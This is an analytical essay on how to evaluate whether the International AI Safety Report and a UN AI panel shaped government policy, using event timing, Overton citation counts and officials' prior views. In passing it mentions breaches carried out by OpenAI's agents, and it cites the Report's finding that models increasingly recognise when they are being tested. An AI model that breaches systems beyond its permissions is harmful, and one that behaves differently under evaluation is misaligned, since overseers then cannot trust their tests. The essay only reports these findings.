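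The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* came out later, only two weeks before Albanese's July speech, which left little time for it to shape a plan of that size. In the speech Albanese mentioned a papal encyclical, Australia's defence strategy and a labour market study by one of his own departments, but neither international assessment. If he wanted outside support for acting on security, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) was a more immediate source. In that statement, dated 22 June, the cyber agencies of Australia and its closest intelligence partners warned that AI was rapidly increasing the scale and speed of attacks.

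The panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach is a better candidate. It came out on 21 September, three days before the rapid review's terms of reference, so it probably had little effect on the review's questions. But the officials conducting the review then had almost seven weeks to read it. Because the brief covered another breach by OpenAI's agents, it could have helped them judge whether the Medicare case was a one-off, and so whether Australia needed general rules or only better defences for old websites. The government has published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it has not released the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Without the report or its working papers, nobody outside government can tell whether the reviewers used the brief.

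### When the order of events misleads

The people who write an assessment can influence policy before they write it. Bengio joined the UK taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, two months before the government commissioned him to chair the Report. If his advice helped turn the taskforce into a permanent institute, that is evidence of his influence, not the Report's. The distinction matters to a funder, who could have had the advice without paying for the assessment.

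Australia has a similar overlap. In January 2024, four months before the interim report, the government promised to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, meaning rules on testing, transparency and accountability. It then appointed a temporary expert group to advise on them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' September 2024 paper says that the group thought AI needed its own regulatory response, and that the interim report "reinforced" this view. The group's members are among the contributors to the first full edition of the Report, according to the department's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). If that edition resembles the Australian proposals, the expert group may have carried the ideas into the Report.

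A policy can follow soon after an assessment without being caused by it. On 25 November 2025, the Australian government announced that it would fund an AI Safety Institute. The Report's second key update, on technical safeguards and risk management, came out the same day, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). But ministers traced the decision to a promise Australia had made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, as Ayres confirmed to reporters in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025).

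The promise itself followed the interim report by less than a week. This short gap is no better evidence of influence, because the interim report's authors had timed it for the summit. Governments also save announcements for summits, so assessments and policies tend to appear together whether or not one affects the other. Australia could also imitate the institutes that the UK and the United States had already set up.

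A short gap between an assessment and a policy announcement has become even less informative as assessments have become more frequent. About 57% of the days from the interim report to 10 November 2026 fall within 90 days after one of the seven publications by the Report and the UN panel. In the last year of that period the share is 84%, so a government that announced policies on random dates that year would usually have done so within three months after an international assessment.

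Reversals are just as easy to misread. In December 2025, ten months after the first full edition, the Australian government put its ten proposed guardrails on hold when it released a national AI plan. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that this gave business what it wanted. The Report may still have had influence in Australia, because the same plan included the new institute, which the government might have dropped as well without the Report.

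The Report may also have helped to limit the retreat in Britain. The UK renamed its institute but kept it, and went on co-leading joint tests with other countries' institutes after the United States had stopped taking part, according to Rachovitsa. But the same could be said of any reversal, so the claim is credible only if someone in government proposed a deeper cut and then withdrew it. In Australia, the evidence might be an earlier draft of the national plan that left out the institute, with a comment from an official citing the Report as a reason to put it back. If every draft included the institute because of the promise made in Seoul, the Report did not save it.

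## Counting citations in policy documents

Citations can show that someone in government had heard of an assessment. Comparing dates can't show this, although it can rule out influence. If a ministry's white paper names the Report, someone who worked on the paper knew that the Report existed, and an evaluator can read the passage to see what they used it for. Databases now cover millions of policy documents, so counting citations is quick, but finding out whether the count reflects influence takes much longer because someone has to read the passages.

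As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of policy citations to the Report. When an organisation lists citations of its own work, it can include items that don't show anyone using its findings. For example, one entry in the OECD's list for its AI work, *OECD.AI cited by government and other institutions*, describes the OECD's continuing collaboration with the European Commission.

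### How Overton makes a count

Much of the recent research on policy citations relies on Overton, a commercial database that opened in 2019. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, report that the database collects public documents from the websites of more than 30,000 organisations, including governments, think tanks, charities and intergovernmental bodies such as the World Bank. The documents range from white papers and clinical guidelines to parliamentary transcripts. Adie founded Overton, and the company that runs it paid for the study, but researchers elsewhere have since found gaps in the data similar to those the study reported.

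Policy documents often have no bibliography, so Overton's software has to look for references throughout the text. According to Overton's *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?*, the software cuts each document into chunks, usually paragraphs, and scores every chunk for signs of a reference, such as italics, authors' names or "et al." If the score is high enough, the software tries to pick out the title, year and source. It then searches for them in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, or among Overton's own policy documents. If a search result is similar enough to the original paragraph, the software records a citation.

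Stricter matching thresholds produce fewer false matches but more missed references, and Overton would rather miss some references than record false matches. It aims to get at least 98% of its scholarly matches right and to find at least 80% of references. It says its software finds 95% or more of references to journal articles in most English-language sources.

Overton defines policy documents broadly, as those "written primarily for or by policymakers". In the Crossref interview *Drawing on the Research Nexus with Policy documents*, the company says its sources include "anyone who's trying to influence a government policy maker". A citation in a lobby group's pamphlet therefore adds as much to a count as one in a minister's strategy.

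In *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022) studied 10,846 climate policy documents from Overton. They found that the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that appears in a public database of climate disinformation, had cited 12,914 climate papers, more than the European Commission's own research centre. Counting these citations as influence on policy would be a mistake. A think tank that opposes AI regulation could likewise raise the Report's citation count by attacking it.

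The total on the dashboard can also be misleading. Overton's *Understanding policy document search results* explains that it counts PDF files, so one national strategy with a separate annex and three translations could appear five times.

### What the index covers well and badly

Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined all 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. The software found references to scholarly publications in only 7.7% of them. The share depended heavily on who issued the document.

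| Issuer | Share of all documents | Share of the issuer's documents with a scholarly reference |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Others, such as open repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% |

Only 7.4% of government documents cite other policy documents, compared with 38.0% of think tank documents. Most government documents cite nothing that the software can detect, so if a ministry never cites the Report, that is weak evidence that its officials never used it. The low figures for governments may reflect references the software missed as well as officials' citation habits.

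Overton applies stricter thresholds when looking for references in paragraphs that are not in English, and its methods work best on Western styles of reference. English-language documents make up 67.1% of the index but supply 83.3% of the scholarly references, according to Murat and colleagues. The United States accounts for 40.0% of all documents, while Asia, Africa and Latin America are underrepresented. Szomszor and Adie note that China publishes more research articles than any country except the United States, yet it ranked eighth among countries in the index. A count of fifty American citations of the Report and two Chinese ones would therefore be very weak evidence about where it had more influence.

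How often policy documents cite research also depends on its subject. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, checked 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them. The figure was 12.34% in the social sciences and humanities but 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. An evaluator should therefore compare the Report with other assessments of AI, since a comparison with a health or economics report would make almost any work on AI look neglected. The Report has an advantage over ordinary AI papers because it reviews existing research. Across all subjects, policy documents had cited about 8% of review articles and 4.4% of other articles.

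Citations also take years to build up. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 6.47% of publications from 2010 but 0.78% of those from 2019. In the climate study, the average gap between a paper and the policy document that cited it was 5.8 years. The Report's second edition is ten months old, so a low count today would not be a sign of failure. A new edition could also start to replace it long before most of its citations would normally appear.

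Trends over time are even harder to interpret, because Overton keeps adding documents. In June 2020 it held 2.73 million, of which about 14.5% cited research. Five years later the index was more than six times as large, and the share citing research had fallen to 7.7%. Murat and colleagues think the growing proportion of government documents may explain part of this fall, though they can't exclude a real decline in the use of science. Similarly, if citations to the Report doubled between 2025 and 2026, the reason might be that Overton had added documents from more ministries.

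Despite these problems, citation counts are somewhat related to other evidence of influence. Szomszor and Adie compared Overton's figures for 67,702 publicly funded British research projects with the policy influence that the researchers had reported to their funders. The correlation was 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it varied a lot between subjects. This supports counting only modestly, because the researchers were judging their own influence and may have looked for citations when they did so.

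### Why AI assessments are easy to miscount

The Report has appeared under more than one title and at several web addresses. The interim version was called the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The UK government put the first full edition on its website, but later withdrew the page and sent readers to the Report's new site. Bengio and colleagues also posted the second edition to arXiv, a site for research papers, with a UK government series number.

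Overton's software can't match a scholarly paper that is missing from Crossref unless Overton has separately indexed the paper as a policy document. arXiv registers its papers with another agency, DataCite, so a citation of the Report's arXiv copy could go uncounted even though a citation of the government copy would be counted. Overton also warns that when several documents in a series share a title, it sometimes credits a citation to the wrong one. This could make a comparison of dates unreliable, because a database might list a policy from December 2025 as citing the Report's second edition, which was published later.

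Citation counts miss even more of the influence on laws. Bornmann and colleagues point out that the closer a document is to a decision, the fewer citations it tends to have, and that the final legal text usually has none. They suggest picturing a chain from scientific assessments to policy briefs, then government reports and finally legislation. The Report could therefore shape a statute without being cited in it. An evaluator should instead search the papers around a bill, such as committee reports, impact assessments and the government's replies to a consultation.

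Briefings are even harder to trace through citations. Overton collects only public documents, but the Report's advisers presumably often promote its findings in meetings and private memos. A citation count would miss a private two-page summary that persuaded the people drafting a bill.

Other citations are easy to find but are weak evidence that the Report changed policy, because they come from organisations that helped to produce it. For example, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources cites the Report on a web page that names the country's adviser. The page shows only that Australia took part and publicised its role.

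It is difficult to decide which organisations are too close to the Report for their citations to count. The first edition's experts included representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations. Excluding all of those governments would leave hardly any important AI policy. A better rule is to exclude only the office that houses the secretariat, those where the writers and advisers work, and any that commissioned or paid for the Report. A transport regulator in the same country would still count. The evaluator should write the rule down before seeing the results, since a small change in it could remove or restore dozens of citations.

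### The route through think tanks

Even a perfect count of direct citations would miss officials who learned of the Report's findings from someone else's document. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) measured how common such indirect routes are, using Overton's records of about 2 million American policy documents issued from 1998 to 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations.

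Kim and colleagues divided the 81,163 policy documents that government organisations had cited by whether they cited any scientific publications. Documents that cited no science usually came from other government organisations, while those that did came most often from think tanks. Congress relied on think tanks the most, with close to 58% of its citations to science-based documents going to them. Committees tended to cite think tanks that shared the majority party's politics.

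The pattern held in 13 of 17 policy areas. But when Kim and colleagues sorted the documents by field of research, think tanks were the main source in only 8 of 22 fields, so the route may matter less for some sciences. It may also matter less outside the United States, because think tanks are unusually important in the US and other governments do more of this work themselves. Kim and colleagues also set a low bar by counting a document as science-based if it cites a single paper. Their study shows which documents officials cited, but not whether the science in them made any difference.

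In a 2021 study described by Bornmann and colleagues, Yin and colleagues found that national governments got their science during the Covid-19 pandemic largely through intergovernmental organisations such as the World Health Organization. The OECD and the UN could play a similar part for AI.

Suppose a think tank publishes a brief on testing that relies on the Report, and a congressional committee then cites the brief. The committee's document doesn't add to the Report's citation count, although it may be the most important use of the Report. Overton's *Find policy to policy citations* describes searches that can find such cases. The evaluator looks for think-tank documents that cite the Report, then for government documents that cite those.

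These searches produce many false positives. The committee may have cited the brief for a cost estimate that had nothing to do with the Report. The evaluator has to read both passages and keep the case only if the committee took from the brief the same point that the brief took from the Report.

The think tank may also have held its view before the Report existed. Bengio and colleagues list the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI among the organisations that reviewed the second edition. All three publish their own work on AI policy. If a government document cites one of them for an idea that is also in the Report, the idea could have started with the think tank and reached the Report through the think tank's review.

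### An early attempt to link AI research and policy

*MAIR* (2021) describes one of the first systems for automatically tracing links between AI research and AI policy. The researchers collected 196 policy documents from two public databases, one run by the OECD and the other by the British foundation Nesta. Their software compared these documents with the details of 164,105 AI papers on arXiv and recorded a link if a document contained a paper's arXiv number, or its title together with an author's name.

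The analysis found 202 links from 37 policy documents to 146 papers. The other policy documents, about four in five, had no detectable reference to any of the papers, even though all the documents were about AI. The true share without references is probably somewhat lower, because the method would miss a reference with a shortened title and many relevant publications are not on arXiv.

The team looked more closely at research on explainable AI, which tries to make the reasons for a system's outputs understandable. Policy documents had cited 16 of the 525 papers in the network, and nearly half of those 16 were among the network's 20 most prominent. As a group, the cited papers were far more prominent than a random selection of papers available at the time. Their prominence makes it harder to show that an assessment led officials to a particular study, because officials could have come across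 a famous paper almost anywhere. If a ministry cites an obscure study that the Report also discusses, the Report is a more plausible source.

The most useful part of *MAIR* for an evaluator is its classification of policy documents by function: diagnoses of the current situation, ethical principles, strategies, proposals for regulation, regulations, and documents that set up new organisations. A citation in a proposal for regulation is more interesting than one in a diagnosis, because a proposal is closer to a decision.

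Even this fairly simple sorting was difficult. Two trained people working from the same documents agreed on the category 77% of the time, and a third settled the rest. Determining the purpose of a citation in a document is likely to be at least as hard.

### A procedure for counting

An evaluator who wants a count that bears on influence can take four steps:

1. Search for every name that officials might have used. For the Report these include the interim title, the titles of the key updates, translations, "the Bengio report", the web addresses, and the arXiv and government series numbers. Search the full text of documents as well as the database's list of matched references, and check the websites of ministries and parliaments that it may not cover.
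2. Remove duplicates. Translations, annexes and copies in other archives belong to one document. A draft and a final version also count once, but keep both files, because they can show when the citation appeared.
3. Separate the issuers by hand. Overton's labels are a starting point, but Bornmann and colleagues found that it listed the Committee on Climate Change, an official adviser to the British government, as a think tank. Some archives also hold documents that other organisations wrote.
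4. Read each passage and code what the citation does. It may give background, support a policy that the government has already announced, accompany a change of policy, or criticise the Report.

Overton's software can display the passage where a citation occurs, but only if it finds a clear bibliography in the document. Overton says this feature does not yet support numbered footnotes, and it also leaves out ambiguous references. In these cases, someone has to open the PDF and find the passage.

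The coder can't always choose a code from the passage alone. Before recording a change of policy, the coder needs to check when the first public sign of the policy appeared. Two people should code every document independently, and the evaluator should publish how often they agreed.

### From 120 citations to three

Suppose an evaluator searches for the Report and gets 120 hits. The figures here are invented.

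| Step | Hits removed | Hits left |
|---|---|---|
| Search for all name variants | | 120 |
| Remove duplicates | 30 | 90 |
| Set aside bodies tied to the Report | 36 | 54 |
| Set aside non-government bodies | 24 | 30 |

Of the 30 government documents, 18 mention the Report only as background, for example in a paragraph on international efforts to understand AI. Another 9 use it to support a policy the government had already announced. The remaining 3 cite it alongside a change of policy.

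Suppose one of the 3 documents is procurement guidance that now requires suppliers to hand over their test results and cites the Report's evidence on where tests fail. In another, a regulator drops a plan to classify models only by the computing power used to train them, and cites the Report on how uncertain such measures are. The third is a strategy that increases a testing institute's funding and mentions the Report in the same paragraph, but cites none of its findings.

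These citations show that someone involved in each document knew of the Report by the time of publication and thought it worth citing alongside the new policy. In the first two documents, the citations also identify a finding that could have affected the policy, which gives the evaluator officials to contact and drafts to request. The citation in the strategy is a weaker lead, because any respected report would have fitted that paragraph equally well.

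The citations do not show that the officials read the Report before they decided. The procurement office may have copied its requirement from another country and looked for evidence afterwards. The citations also do not show what the regulator would have done without the Report, since companies could have been making the same complaint about its plan for months.

The Report may have influenced fewer or more than three policies. All three changes might have happened anyway, and the Report might have strongly influenced other policies that don't cite it. Some of the nine citations in support of existing policies may also have persuaded opponents.

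The number 3 is uncertain. If the two coders agreed on 77% of the 30 documents, the rate *MAIR* reports for its own categories, they would disagree about roughly 7, more than twice the number in the group that matters most. The evaluator should therefore report both the final figure and how many documents either coder placed in that group.

A comparison group would make the result more informative. The evaluator could take 200 government documents on AI from the same countries and months that do not cite the Report, and code them for policy changes in the same way. If 20 of them announced a change, the rate would be 10%, the same as for the 30 documents that cite the Report, and there would be no sign that citing documents were more likely to contain new policy. A higher rate among the citing documents would be better evidence that the Report had an influence, but it could also arise because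 officials planning a major change write longer documents with more references.

The 60 documents the evaluator set aside are worth keeping. A ministry may have cited one of the 24 from non-government bodies, so a search for indirect routes to policy should start with those. The 36 from tied bodies may include real changes of policy, particularly where an adviser took a finding back to their own department. The evaluator should list the two groups separately so that readers who would have excluded different documents can redo the count.

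## Why officials cite assessments they already agree with

A minister who already worries about frontier AI is more likely than a sceptical colleague both to cite the Report and to regulate. What she believed or wanted before the Report reached her could explain both the citation and the policy, even if she learned nothing from it. Prior views are easier to miss than confounders such as an accident or an election because they don't appear on a timeline.

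Suppose an evaluator sorts 60 hypothetical ministries by whether they took frontier risks seriously in early 2023, before anyone had proposed the Report. The evaluator then checks which ministries cited the Report and which made testing of new models compulsory.

| Ministry's view in early 2023 | Cited the Report | Did not cite the Report |
|---|---|---|
| Took frontier risks seriously | 16 of 20 made testing compulsory (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
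| Did not take them seriously | 1 of 5 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| All ministries | 17 of 25 (68%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |

Among ministries that started from the same view, those that cited the Report required tests no more often than those that didn't. Overall, ministries that cited the Report were almost twice as likely to require tests (bottom row), but only because most of them were already worried.

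At least four practices can lead officials to cite assessments they already agree with. Officials choose which evidence to cite, interpret evidence to fit what they believe, commission assessments of problems they already take seriously, and appoint advisers who share their concerns.

### Choosing which evidence to cite

The best data on selective citing come from the US Congress. For *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Furnas, LaPira and Wang used the Overton database to collect 49,345 committee reports and hearing documents going back to 1995. They added 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. They matched the 424,199 scientific references in these documents to Dimensions, a database of 122 million publications that records each paper's field, date and citations.

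Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees, after allowing for the year and for lasting differences between committees. The gap appeared in 20 of 23 scientific fields and 15 of 17 policy areas. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

Furnas and colleagues also followed 80 committees through 13 two-year Congresses. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the next congressional term, an increase of 0.58 standard deviations.

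When a committee's majority changes, the committee keeps its jurisdiction and many of its members, and the research it could cite is the same the day before and the day after. If citations depended mainly on how much relevant science existed, or on how technical the committee's subject was, a new majority should make little difference. A slow trend could also have produced the change if the committees were already citing more science before they switched, but Furnas and colleagues looked for a similar jump in the preceding Congresses and found none. So the amount of science a committee cites depends on which party controls it.

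This design doesn't show why citations change when party control changes. A new majority holds hearings on different subjects and invites different witnesses. Hearing documents include witnesses' prepared statements, so the witnesses may have chosen many of the references. Consistent with this, the gap between the parties was largest in documents from committee meetings. An evaluator can conclude that party control affects citations, but not that each member cites whatever supports a fixed belief.

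The parties also cite different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the papers were cited by both sides. Some of this is inevitable, because a paper with a single citation can't have been cited by both. Furnas and colleagues therefore calculated how much overlap to expect if party had no effect on who cited what, keeping each party's and each paper's citation count the same, and got 12 to 13%. Among papers with at least two citations, 31.1% were cited by committees under both parties, compared with 58.7% expected by chance. For think tanks, the figures were 20.5% and 50.6%.

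Democrats and Republicans cite different science even when they write about the same issue. Furnas and colleagues paired documents from opposite sides that had nearly identical titles, and the overlap in their citations was still far below what chance would produce. Pairs from the same side cited more similar science than pairs from opposite sides did. In one example, the left-of-centre Urban Institute and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute cited 62 papers between them on the minimum wage, with only one in common. The Urban Institute cited research on how the minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only research on jobs.

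Officials can cite the International AI Safety Report in support of a policy they already favour without misquoting it. Bengio and colleagues write in the second edition that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested. A ministry that wants compulsory tests can cite the finding on weapons, and one that opposes them can cite the finding on reliability.

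To detect selective citing, an evaluator has to read what the official left out. If a strategy cites three findings from a chapter and omits the two that count against its policy, the drafters probably chose the policy first. An evaluator can also compare citations before and after a change of government. If a ministry's citations of the second edition rise or fall sharply after an election, the new ministers' views explain the shift better than the Report's text, which hasn't changed.

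### Research that both parties cite

Prior agreement is less likely to explain why an official cites a finding that doesn't suit her. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) uses the same kind of data to study papers that both parties cited. These made up 6.70% of the total, compared with the 14.08% expected if party played no role.

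The papers that both parties cited were unusually prominent. On average, other researchers had cited them 63 times as often as a typical paper of the same field and age, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one party had cited. They were also older, less likely to be preprints and more likely to have appeared in the media. Most of these differences remained when Furnas and Wang compared papers on almost the same topic.

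This suggests that research tends to be cited by both parties only after it is well established, which is a bad sign for the Report, since each edition is current for only about a year. The Report's subject also makes bipartisan citation seem less likely. In computer science, papers cited by both parties were only 20 to 25% as common as chance would predict, while in economics and energy they were about half as common. In Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, Furnas said that the more political a topic is, the more partisan its science seems to be.

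A few citations of the Report from officials who had opposed AI regulation would therefore be more useful to an evaluator than dozens from its supporters. The evaluator would still have to read them, because one side may cite a paper favourably and the other unfavourably, as Furnas points out in Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science* (2026). Furnas and Wang also stress that their results are correlational, so they can't say whether both parties cited the same papers because the evidence was good or because the papers were too famous to ignore.

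### Reading evidence to fit a view

Two officials can cite the same finding and disagree about what it means. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey testing how politicians interpret evidence. It was sent to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part. Three early questions measured how far each councillor preferred public to private provision of services. Later, the councillors saw fictitious figures on two providers and had to say which performed better.

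In one version, 47 parents were satisfied with one school and 9 were dissatisfied, while 107 were satisfied with the other school and 32 were not. The first school has fewer satisfied parents but a higher rate of satisfaction, 84% against 77%, so there is one right answer, which takes some arithmetic to find. When the schools were called A and B, 77% or slightly fewer of the councillors got it right, whatever their politics.

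The results changed when the labels read "public" and "private". Between 84 and 98% of councillors whose views the figures supported answered correctly, compared with 38 to 61% of those whose views the figures most contradicted. Baekgaard and colleagues found the same pattern for road maintenance, a much less political subject, although one of their four comparisons was not statistically significant.

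The researchers expected more evidence to help, and gave all the councillors another exercise with one, three or five rows of figures about patients' recovery after injuries. Every row favoured the same provider by about the same margin. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between councillors who favoured private provision and those who favoured public provision grew from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the result, whose estimated success rate rose from 77% to 92%. Those who disliked it hardly improved. The pattern was similar when the public provider did better, but in that case the effect of extra rows was not statistically significant.

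Some of this could be reasonable, since a councillor with long experience of private schools might give little weight to one small table. Baekgaard and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because they had asked the councillors to judge from the figures alone and because it wouldn't explain why adding rows to the table widened the gap. But the exercise was also artificial in that the figures were invented, nothing depended on the answers, and the councillors couldn't answer "don't know".

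Later experiments are more encouraging. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts*, surveyed American state and local policymakers about needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. He chose these debates because the expert view suits Democrats on some of them and Republicans on others. According to Gaines, in *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians*, randomly chosen respondents who read a summary of expert opinion were more likely than the rest to take a position close to the experts', even where the experts disagreed with the respondent's party. Lee then showed the summary to the others and asked for their positions again. Those who had agreed least with the experts moved the most, perhaps partly because they had the furthest to go.

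Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts*, reran Lee's analysis and got nearly identical results. This makes a mistake in the calculations unlikely, but it doesn't show that a new group of officials would respond the same way.

Other researchers have also found that officials change their beliefs in response to evidence. In *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases*, published by Good Authority, Bergan and colleagues describe an experiment with 232 elected local officials. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale, but a single small study or an anecdote barely changed it. Nakajima found that officials in American education agencies changed their beliefs after seeing research, but the effect was large and lasting only if they got a brief, accessible explanation.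 Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) found in *How Research Affects Policy* that Brazilian mayors also updated their beliefs and were willing to pay to see the results of evaluations.

These results are compatible with the Danish ones, because Baekgaard and colleagues tested whether politicians could work out an unwelcome answer for themselves, whereas Lee told his respondents what the experts had concluded. Politicians may well misread a table that contradicts their views and still move towards a conclusion that someone states plainly. If so, a two-page briefing on the Report has a better chance of changing a sceptic's mind than the full text. The briefing will probably work best on subjects where the evidence is strong, which excludes many of the most contested risks.

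Even if an official changed her mind about AI, expert evidence might not be the reason. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, tested different ways of presenting AI to American state legislators and found that stories were as persuasive as expert information. A legislator who met a constituent who had received a phone call from a cloned voice could reach the same view as one who read the Report.

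An evaluator can check for biased reading by comparing an official's summary of a passage with the passage itself. Errors that all favour the ministry's existing policy suggest bias, especially if another ministry's errors favour the opposite policy. An accurate summary of an unwelcome finding is good evidence that the official took the assessment seriously.

### Commissioning the Report and choosing its Chair

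Governments can shape the evidence before anyone writes it, because they decide which problems to have assessed. The UK commissioned the Report after it had built a taskforce on frontier AI and called a summit on the subject. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, later said that when she commissioned it she had been clear it had to reflect the importance of international cooperation. "This is exactly what the report does," she added, in the UK government's announcement of the interim version. An evaluator can conclude from her praise that the Report met her specification, but not that it changed her mind.

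The summit's other guests gave their approval even earlier. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, all the countries at Bletchley welcomed the plan for a report. The report had no findings yet, so they can only have been welcoming the idea. They had also all accepted an invitation to discuss AI safety.

The Report's secretariat is close to British policy as well. The UK promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home for it, according to the government's page on the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues list 14 secretariat staff for the second edition, nine of them from the UK's AI Security Institute. British ministers founded the Institute to test frontier models, so if it now cites the Report on the value of testing, its founding purpose is enough to explain why.

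The choice of Chair is similar evidence, because ministers knew Bengio's views when they appointed him. The UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) records that he was already an adviser to the taskforce, and that the vice-chair of its advisory board was Matt Clifford, the prime minister's joint representative for the summit. When Bengio accepted the job in November 2023, he said in the government's press release that there had been "not nearly enough investment into protecting the public", and he praised Britain for launching the Institute.

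Because of Bengio's appointment, when British policy agrees with him, an evaluator can't assume the agreement began with the Report. The appointment doesn't make the Report's findings wrong or one-sided. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and some of the people involved are known sceptics. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the second edition, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, which argues that many claims about AI are exaggerated.

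Both mechanisms leave traces in documents written before the assessment. Terms of reference that describe a risk as serious, or a speech that promises to act on it, show that the commissioning government had already made up its mind about the problem. To judge how officials chose the advisers, an evaluator would want the list of candidates, everything the candidates had published on the subject, and the reasons for rejecting some of them. If the officials considered only people who shared their concerns, the advisers were very unlikely to tell them to worry less. If they appointed a known sceptic who ended up endorsing a warning, they are more likely to have learned something from it.

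Governments may also stop commissioning evidence that disappoints them. *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments* reports that policymakers wanted fewer experiments after a large one showed that a widely used programme didn't work. They had been too optimistic about the programme, and they did adjust their views. If governments treat AI assessments the same way, the assessments that survive for several editions will tend to be those whose sponsors like the results, and they will look more influential than assessments usually are.

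### Which governments welcomed the Report

Ministers from the UK and India wrote forewords to the second edition, and each found their own government's priorities in it. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote about building trust so that people adopt AI and the UK's commitment to its AI Security Institute. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for information technology, linked safety to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data, a subject that has no section of its own in the Report. Both forewords are generous, but someone who knew the two governments could have written much of them without reading the Report.

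The United States was more critical. Bengio has said that it commented on earlier versions of the second edition but declined to back the final one. American officials therefore had access to much the same evidence as the British and Indian ones but reacted differently. The same division appeared in the summer of 2026, when the UN panel presented its first report. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the American speaker emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty, while the EU's speaker called for a credible, independent scientific baseline. If an evaluator can predict each government's reaction from what it was saying a year earlier, the content of the assessment probably had little influence on that reaction.

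The governments that nominated advisers to the second edition include China, Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and Switzerland, which hardly share one view of AI, so the already convinced were not the only ones to take part. But nominating an adviser requires very little of a government. The Report also states that its advisory panel doesn't endorse any policy, which makes it easier for governments that disagree to sit on it together.

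### How an assessment can influence people who already agree

A supporter of the Report could still reply that an assessment can influence officials who already agree with it, since they are the most likely to read it and act on it. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, an experiment by García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues, local policymakers were much more likely to adopt a policy when the organisation that told them about it shared their ideology. Shared views may therefore help an assessment change policy, though they could also explain the policy without it.

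The reply is right, but it changes the claim. If the official already wanted to regulate AI, the Report can't be why she wanted to. It could still have affected her actions in three ways.

An assessment may strengthen a view an official already holds, as the interim report reportedly did for Australia's temporary expert group. This is easy to claim, so an evaluator should look for signs that the official then put more effort into the policy. For example, a minister who had supported compulsory tests for two years might suddenly add them to the legislative programme, or agree to cut something else to pay for them.

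The Report could also have made her view more specific. Many governments wanted "safe AI" in 2023 without knowing what to require. The second edition describes practices such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and having companies commit in advance to what they will do if a model crosses one. If a ministry's earlier papers contain only the general aim and its 2026 bill contains a threshold, the evaluator can try to trace where the threshold came from. The Report is a plausible source if the bill's threshold shares a detail with it that other sources lack.

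Finally, the Report could have protected a policy she already supported, for example by giving her evidence to use against a finance ministry that wanted to close a testing institute. Her views would not have changed, but the institute might have closed without the Report.

Critics and supporters often misunderstand each other because they compare the policy with different alternatives. Critics say the minister would have proposed a testing law anyway, supporters answer that it would have been weaker or would have failed, and both can be right. The Report didn't cause Britain's concern about frontier AI, but it might have helped British officials choose what to test for in 2025, which wouldn't have required them to change their minds.

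### Measuring what officials thought beforehand

Testing any of these claims requires a record of what officials thought before the assessment. Their memories are a poor substitute, because people who have come to agree with a report may forget that they once thought otherwise. Documents from the time are better, although each kind has weaknesses.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
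|---|---|---|
| Speeches and manifestos | Which risks officials named and what they promised to do | Promises are cheap, and speakers adapt to their audience |
| Votes | Whether a politician supported a particular rule | Parties tell members how to vote, and one bill can contain many rules |
| Consultations | Which options a ministry favoured and which objections it had heard | Ministries sometimes include options they have no intention of choosing |
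| Budgets | How much a government would pay to deal with the problem | Broad budget lines can hide spending on AI |
| Surveys | How many officials held a view before a given date | Anonymous answers can't be linked to a particular decision |

Budgets and votes deserve the most weight when the records conflict. A minister who calls AI an existential threat but gives the testing institute no money either doesn't believe it or couldn't persuade her colleagues. In both cases, her speech is poor evidence of what the government would have done.

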